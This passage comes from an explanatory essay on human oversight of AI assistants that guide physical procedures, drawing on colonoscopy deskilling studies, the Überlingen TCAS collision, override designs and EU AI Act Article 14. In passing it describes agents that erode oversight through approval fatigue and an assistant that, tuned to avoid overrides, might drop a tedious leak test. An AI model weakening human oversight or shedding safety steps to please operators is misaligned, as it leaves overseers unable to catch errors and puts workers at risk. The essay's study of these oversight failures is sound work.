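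After the check passed, participants did some further checking in 65 of the 71 cases, such as running more examples or asking the agent to look again. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as repeating an example that already worked. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 30 of those they recognised it. Most failures therefore came before anyone had seen evidence of a problem. Similarly, a technician who sees the green tick might tug at the housing, find it firm, and still miss a leak.

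Every participant had the automated tests, so the study doesn't show that passing results caused the misses. Its findings do indicate that how often people check would be a poor measure of complacency. Time was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

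Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents tend to weaken human oversight. An agent generates plans, actions and results faster than anyone can review them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to the work and to what they approve, which leaves them less able to step in when needed. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training could reinforce the problem, for instance if developers treat careless approvals as evidence that the system did well.

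The position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about software. An operator in a guided procedure can't become as detached from the work, because she does every step by hand. But she can stop judging whether a step has succeeded. If the next instruction appears only after a green tick, she may come to treat the tick as the goal of the step.

### Does the ability to check fade?

Complacency should disappear once the person knows the check is gone, but a loss of skill would remain. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible adenomas (growths that may become cancerous) on the video. It aids detection during a physical procedure but doesn't provide instructions for the next step.

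In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4%. The estimated fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

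Critics doubt that the AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the heavier workload might be to blame. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the mix of patients or the season could have changed. The detection rate with AI gives the critics some support, because at 25.3%, according to a media release on Scimex, it was also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. That gap could be due to chance, but it would fit with something having made adenomas harder to find with or without AI.

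The best counter-evidence comes from a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a rougher measure than how often they found an adenoma.

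| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group had become significantly better or worse without AI. AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but the benefit didn't clearly last.

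A modest loss of skill would fit both studies, so they conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian estimate allows for a drop of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, and the Polish estimate allows for a drop as small as 11%. The Norwegian doctors also used AI for only about 50 to 300 procedures each, so that trial can't rule out a loss after years of use.

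AI might even help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of quality, but the study used past records from only six doctors. AI might also cause colonoscopists to lose skill, but this is unproven.

Gan and Gan offer a reason to expect such losses even where nobody is careless. Their model treats the ability to check as a stock that shrinks without practice:

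*K*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d*)·*K*ₜ + *n*ₜ

*K* is the current level of skill, *d* is the share lost in each period, and *n* is the new skill from practice and training. While a good automated checker is working, extra skill helps people catch few additional errors. Practice costs money, so an organisation that wants to keep total costs down pays for less of it.

In the model's numerical example, a better checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But the organisation using it stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, staff there catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the weaker checker. If these rates stayed fixed, the better checker would still catch more errors overall as long as it worked more than about 81% of the time. However, that total counts all errors equally, so the better checker could still lead to more injuries if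 the errors during an outage are the ones that injure people.

Retraining after a failure also takes time. If it takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each period, their skill declines three times before retraining takes effect. To have one unit of skill left at that point, they must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.37 units. In the short term, staff can compensate by being more suspicious. In the same example, letting them reject 20% of good work instead of 5% raises detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%.

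These are invented numbers in a model, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that the colonoscopy and aviation evidence doesn't isolate the mechanism. The link between practice and skill is better supported. They cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. US nuclear regulators already apply this idea by requiring reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to stay active. A similar rule for the filter job might require technicians to do every tenth leak test by hand, with the automated check off.

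### Which designs keep people checking?

Most evidence on this question comes from settings other than guided procedures. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks manual assembly. An overhead camera monitors someone assembling a pneumatic piston, and the software passes a stage only if the part, its orientation, the tool and the path of the person's hand all match those expected for that stage. Otherwise it gives a reason and lets the person try again. If the software misses something the person did, they can advance it manually, and the software logs the override.

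Eight people used the system with full, partial or no guidance, and the researchers detected no difference in how many stages failed. The automated check ran in every condition, so the study doesn't show whether it made people inspect their own work less. The instructions and the check also rely on the same camera and record of progress, so one mistake can make both wrong. The piston task may have hidden this weakness.

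The filter job shows how that could go wrong. Suppose the assistant wrongly records that the technician reopened the inlet valve at step 17, and so runs the leak test on an unpressurized housing. A check that looks only for falling pressure would find none and show a green tick. An independent check would first measure whether the housing was under pressure, rather than rely on the assistant's record.

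A second AI model, or the same model reviewing its own work, is a less independent check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, argues that a model's critique of itself isn't an independent check. It cites ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own output. Newer models may judge better than GPT-4, but they still can't determine pressure from a video that doesn't show the gauge.

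Having the technician judge first is a promising way to keep her checking. She would record "holds" or "leaks" before the tick appeared, and would inspect more closely if she recorded "leaks" or the check gave a rejection. The tennis study is the best field evidence that people can stay accurate under this arrangement, although it had no comparison group of officials who saw Hawk-Eye's answer first. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Judging first takes more time, however, and a technician who has recorded "holds" 200 times may start to enter it without looking because she knows the check will follow.

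Planted errors would reveal whether she was still looking. In the Berlin experiments described earlier, experiencing a failure made people better at catching the next one of the same kind. The programming study suggests the effect may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failure they could see, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a reason to vary and repeat planted errors but not a guide to how often to repeat them.

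In physical work, the safest place to plant an error is in the check's verdict. A supervisor could show a green tick for a practice housing she knows is leaking, then reveal the trick before anyone uses the machine. This also measures *m* in the two-layer formula, which can't be calculated from ordinary records because nobody counts the faults everyone missed. Measuring it well takes many trials. A technician who catches 16 of 20 planted faults has an estimated catch rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

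Random audits, in which someone reinspects a sample of finished work, directly catch very few faults. If 6% of faults get past both layers and an auditor reinspects one job in 20, the audit finds at most 0.3% of all faults. An audit is therefore worthwhile only if it makes people more careful or reveals how often the check is wrong.

The evidence that audits make people more careful is weak. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of group, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel more responsible. The tennis results also suggest that people may respond to review by avoiding the mistakes that are most embarrassing when caught. A stronger reason to use audits is that a company can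 measure the check's real miss rate, provided the auditor inspects jobs that passed as well as those that failed.

The check could also show evidence and leave the verdict to the operator. After the leak test, the display might plot the pressure over the past minute and ask her whether the housing holds. Making evidence available isn't enough, because Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen as the aid and still missed 41% of the unannounced events. The programmers did much better once they had produced revealing evidence themselves, recognising the defect in 30 of 35 cases, but the programmers who produced such evidence were probably also more skilled. This suggests that the operator should have to use the evidence to answer, for example by entering the pressure at the start and end of the minute.

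If the display does give a verdict, it could at least show what that verdict covers. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems should highlight the requirements that the passing tests don't cover, though they haven't tried this. In the filter job, the green tick could become "Pressure held at 3 bar for 60 seconds. Cartridge type and bolt torque not checked." The technician would then know which parts of the job only she had inspected.

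## Who should have the last word, and how should the channel be built?

An operator who inspects the work herself will sometimes disagree with the assistant. Someone has to decide whose view prevails, and the answer can differ from step to step. Aviation regulators faced this choice with a collision alarm and took most of the discretion away from the pilots.

### When pilots must follow the machine

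The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, commands them to climb or descend. It is older automation, and its commands are emergency decisions rather than steps in a guided procedure. Each unit queries the transponders of surrounding aircraft and calculates how soon each one will reach its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, a unit issues a warning when that time falls below 48 seconds and a command at 35 seconds, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. If both aircraft have suitable equipment, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

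If the aircraft still aren't separating enough, TCAS can strengthen or reverse its commands. Like other guidance corrected by sensors, it does not use anything the pilots say.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace and a late arrival on a second screen. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Tupolev's did not. Its copilot pointed out the command to climb, a colleague answered that the controller was "guiding us down", and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds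 after the TCAS commands, and all 71 people on board died.

Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan could have worked alone. The controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency. The two TCAS commands were also compatible with each other. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

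In the terms used for guided procedures, the Tupolev's crew made a false override, but they had little way of knowing it. Neither they nor the controller could hear the command in the Boeing's cockpit. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the report because another call overlapped with it. Like an assistant with a wrong state estimate, he was giving instructions for a situation that had already changed.

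The two crews were also following different rules. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly told crews to follow TCAS. According to the FAA, investigators criticised the manufacturer's guide for calling TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could lead pilots to think the controller had priority.

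*SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, currently requires pilots to follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft. An airline manual copied to a pilots' forum, *From our Operations Manual Part A (EU-OPS)*, also gives warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground priority over TCAS commands. Pilots must tell the controller about any command that takes them off their cleared path, according to IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*. They follow the command first and report it as soon as they can, which gives the controller the information that the Zurich controller lacked.

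Even with this rule, pilots often respond incorrectly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 commands from a year of European radar data. A strict method, which compared vertical speed with fixed thresholds, found correct responses in 37.9% of cases after eight seconds and 55.1% after 12. A second method allowed for the time pilots need to react and aircraft need to change direction. After eight seconds, it counted 55.0% of responses as correct and another 31.4% as weak, meaning the aircraft was moving the right way but too slowly.

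Most of these failures don't look like deliberate refusals. Under the second method, about 5% of responses to climb or descend commands went the wrong way. The radar data can't show why pilots responded as they did, but lack of practice may be one reason. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers some of the rarer and more demanding commands only about 30% of the time.

Another remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* proposed this, and some Airbus aircraft can now do it. This usually isn't possible in a guided procedure, because a person does the physical work.

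The TCAS rule makes sense because pilots have only seconds to act, TCAS has information they lack, and safety may depend on two crews making compatible maneuvers. Few steps in the filter job meet these conditions. The job would be more similar if two technicians were working on the same machine, each with an assistant. If one closed the inlet valve so that the other could open the housing, and then reopened it without telling anyone, her override could injure her colleague.

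### Design options for handling an override

The simplest design is free override, in which the operator does what she thinks best and the assistant continues from there. It takes no extra time, and it suits operators who have good evidence the assistant doesn't have, as some of the professionals in the field studies did. But it doesn't filter out false overrides.

A developer could instead ask her to state a reason first, such as "The gauge is at two bar." Having to give a reason may make her look for evidence, but she may also drop a valid objection that she can't put into words. Suppose the requirement cuts her refusals of right instructions from 5% to 2% and her refusals of wrong ones from 60% to 45%. At a 10% error rate, the gain per step rises from +0.003 to +0.018. But if nine in ten mistaken refusals do no harm, the gain falls from +0.044 to +0.034. On these invented numbers, asking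 for a reason helps only where a mistaken refusal would do real damage.

Asking for a justification may also stop working if the assistant does it too often. Like users with approval fatigue, a technician who has to justify herself at every step may stop thinking about her answers and just repeat a phrase the assistant always accepts.

Limited adjustment gives the operator some control without letting her discard the advice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts with an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more willing to use it if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they performed better as a result. These were one-off decisions on a screen, but a similar design could let the technician change a torque by up to 10%, which might keep her from ignoring the assistant altogether. However, she couldn't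 reach the right torque if it were twice the assistant's figure, and a percentage limit doesn't work for instructions without a quantity, such as "unscrew the housing".

Alternatively, a person can set a limit that the algorithm may not cross. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a cap of this kind for business decisions such as fuel prices:

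final decision = min(*x*, *c*)

Here *x* is the algorithm's figure and *c* is the person's cap. In this theory, the cap usually adds nothing if the algorithm approaches the best decision as it receives more data. The cap can help when the algorithm lacks relevant knowledge, relies on a wrong model or receives faulty data.

For the filter job, an experienced technician could cap the torque for a plastic housing at 30 newton metres. If the assistant gave 60 because it had the figure for a steel housing, the cap would catch the mistake. But 30 might be wrong too. A shop can tolerate a price set at the cap for a day, but the wrong torque could crack the housing, so if the assistant gives a figure above the cap, the technician should check the manual rather than default to 30.

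Another design requires a second person's consent before the operator replaces an instruction with her own. This colleague accepts or rejects corrections just as a model would, so the same arithmetic applies. At a 2% error rate, he must be at least five times as likely to approve a valid override as a false one. That is plausible if he has serviced the machine for years or can read a different gauge, but less so if he only hears her account. In Skitka's flight simulator, having a partner didn't help students notice what their aid had missed. The design also requires someone to be available, and the operator has to wait for his decision.

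Finally, the assistant can take likely refusals into account when it chooses its advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who sometimes follows the algorithm and otherwise does what she has always done:

π_eff = *θ*·π_alg + (1 − *θ*)·π_base

π_alg is the algorithm's advice, π_base is her usual practice, and *θ* is the share of the time she follows the advice. π_eff is the resulting mixture. They show that even rare departures from the advice can make the mixture far worse than either the advice or the usual practice alone.

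Suppose the technician normally tightens dry bolts to a high torque, which gives a good seal 95% of the time. The assistant recommends oiling the bolts and using a lower torque, which works 99% of the time. Oil makes bolts easier to turn, so oiled bolts are too tight at the old torque, and dry bolts are too loose at the new one. If she follows each of the two instructions 90% of the time, independently, she gets a good seal only about 81% of the time. The new method beats the old only if she follows each instruction at least about 98% of the time. If she is likely to follow them less often, the assistant should recommend the old method.

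Some field evidence supports this approach. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Sun and colleagues (2022) at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose software recommends a box for each order. The researchers changed the recommendations that warehouse workers were more than 50% likely to overrule. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

People override good advice as well as bad. Some of Alibaba's workers correctly chose smaller boxes than the software recommended, because it ignored that some items fold or compress. Others chose larger ones, possibly to save themselves effort. So an assistant that learned to give only advice people would accept might drop a leak test because technicians found it tedious.

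### Why stopping needs less evidence than substitution

The remaining design lets the operator stop at any time but restricts what she may do in place of the AI's instruction. She needs only a reason for doubt to stop, but to substitute another action she needs to be right that the instruction is wrong and to know what to do instead.

Suppose that following a wrong instruction leads to 300 minutes of repairs, and a three-minute pause is enough to find out who is right. If *q* is the chance that the instruction is wrong, stopping to check is worthwhile when 300*q* > 3, or when *q* is above 1%. The operator should act on her own idea without checking only when *q* is above about 56%, the break-even figure given earlier for someone whose replacements work 80% of the time and who always ruins the step when she overrides a correct instruction. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the instruction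 is wrong, she should stop and check before trying her own idea.

No study described here has compared this design with free override in a guided procedure. The case for the design rests on this difference in evidence, and it weakens as pauses get longer. If stopping delayed her by 100 minutes, it would be worthwhile only if she thought the instruction was at least 33% likely to be wrong. Stopping can also be dangerous. A pilot who pauses to discuss a TCAS command may use up the time left to avoid the other aircraft. In the filter job, a technician who stops during the leak test and walks away leaves a dripping housing under pressure.

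Developers should therefore decide in advance what "stop" means at each step. At step 7 it means leaving the housing on. During the leak test it means closing the inlet valve first, then discussing the problem. If a timed step has no safe stopping point, the assistant should tell the operator before she begins, so she can raise her doubts while waiting would still do little harm.

### Sorting the steps of a procedure

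The right design for a step depends on whether the operator can reverse the step, how much harm a delay would do, and who has the better information. The table applies these tests to four steps of the filter job. The entry for step 18 assumes that only the assistant can read a pressure sensor inside the housing, and that the assistant tells the technician to close the inlet valve at once.

| Step | Can she reverse it? | Cost of a delay | Who knows more? | Rule |
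| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7: unscrew the housing | No, if it is under pressure | A few minutes | The technician, who can read the gauge and try the valve | She can always stop, and she doesn't unscrew it until the gauge reads zero |
| 16: tighten the bolts | Only partly, because too much torque can crack the housing | A few minutes | Usually whoever has the manufacturer's manual | She can always stop, but needs the manual or an experienced colleague to confirm a different torque |
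| 18: close the valve during the leak test | Yes | Possibly a burst housing | The assistant | She closes it first and objects afterwards, unless she can see that closing it would be dangerous |
| 20: reset the service counter | Yes, by correcting the record | Almost none | The technician, who knows which cartridge she fitted | She can override freely, and the assistant records what she did |

Step 18 is the closest to a TCAS command, but unlike in many emergencies, a false alarm would only keep the valve closed for a minute. If the urgent instruction were to dump a tank of expensive chemicals, the designers would need much better evidence that the sensor was reliable before they asked anyone to obey without checking first.

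The sorting also depends on the operator. A technician who has fitted a hundred of these housings may know that the manual is out of date, so her employer could let her change the torque without asking. A novice shouldn't be allowed to change it on her own, but she should be just as free to stop the procedure.

These rules are hard to enforce. The assistant can withhold its next instruction or alert a supervisor, but it can't physically stop the technician. A developer could add a lock that keeps the housing shut while its sensor detects pressure. This would prevent the worst accident in the filter job, but a faulty sensor could stop her from opening a safe housing. The lock would therefore need a release that a supervisor controls.

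Designers should limit such restrictions to the few steps that need them. For software agents, Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend focusing human attention before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or whose consequences would fall on other people. Of the 63 public documents and papers they examined, 40 gave clear information on agents' access to tools, but only six on where checkpoints occur, and only one on how people can contest an action. The sample was not representative, and developers may have controls that they don't publish.

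### Learning from overrides

Overrides can also improve the assistant's later guidance if the developer records enough about them. A useful record includes the instruction, the state estimate behind it, what the operator did, what she saw, and how the step turned out. If technicians keep rejecting the torque the assistant gives for one model of housing and those housings don't leak, the figure is probably wrong.

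The operator's evidence is more useful than her refusal alone. Chen and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) on predicting how long surgery will take, which suggests giving the algorithm people's adjustments instead of their complete forecasts. The adjustments reflect information the algorithm lacks, so they can improve its predictions even if people are less accurate overall. The filter assistant could likewise record "gauge at two bar" along with "refused step 7".

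If the developer instead treated every override as a correction, the assistant would get worse. In the worked example with a 2% error rate, the operator refuses 61 of every 1,000 instructions, and changing them all to match what she did would fix about 10 and spoil 49.

Comparing operators' responses to the same instruction helps to separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. Suppose 20 operators receive an instruction. About 12 will refuse it if it is wrong, and about one will if it is right. A developer who reviews every instruction that at least five of the 20 refuse would catch almost all the wrong ones and review only about 0.3% of the right ones.

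That calculation assumes the technicians make their mistakes independently. If they all learned to tighten dry bolts, most of them might reject a correct instruction to use oil and a lower torque. Counting refusals would then give the wrong answer, so the developer would need to check leak records or ask the manufacturer.

A mistake the assistant learns this way can be hard to find later. Suppose the developer adopts a wrong torque value because experienced technicians prefer it. Novices, who have no view on the right value, follow it too. The override rate falls, so the assistant appears to have improved.

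The log also can't show how a refused instruction would have turned out, a gap it shares with the operator's own experience. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a person learns how good the machine is only from cases where she acts, such as taking a biopsy. Even if she reasons correctly, she may never discover its true accuracy and may go on overruling it indefinitely. A developer who learns only from the operator's log could form the same mistaken view. To avoid this, the developer could independently check some disputed instructions and a sample of undisputed ones.

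### What European law requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

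These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Many procedural assistants would probably fall into neither group, but software that guides an ultrasound scan could come under the later date as a medical device.

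For a guided procedure, the right to override adds little by itself, because the technician can already refuse any instruction. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require the assistant to change its next instruction when she objects. On a plain reading, an assistant could satisfy the override provision even if nothing she said could correct its state estimate.

Ben Green's objection to human oversight policies applies here, because having the right to override an AI doesn't mean people can do it well. Knowing about automation bias may not help much either, since most students in one of the Berlin experiments acted on a false diagnosis despite a warning that the aid could fail.

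Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this objection by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a minimum for how many errors those people must catch, or a maximum for how many correct outputs they may reject.

An employer could include some wrong instructions in practice sessions to measure how often a technician refuses wrong instructions and how often she refuses right ones. If she refuses the wrong torque no more often than the right one, she should still be free to stop, but the manual or an experienced colleague should have the last word on how much she tightens the bolts.
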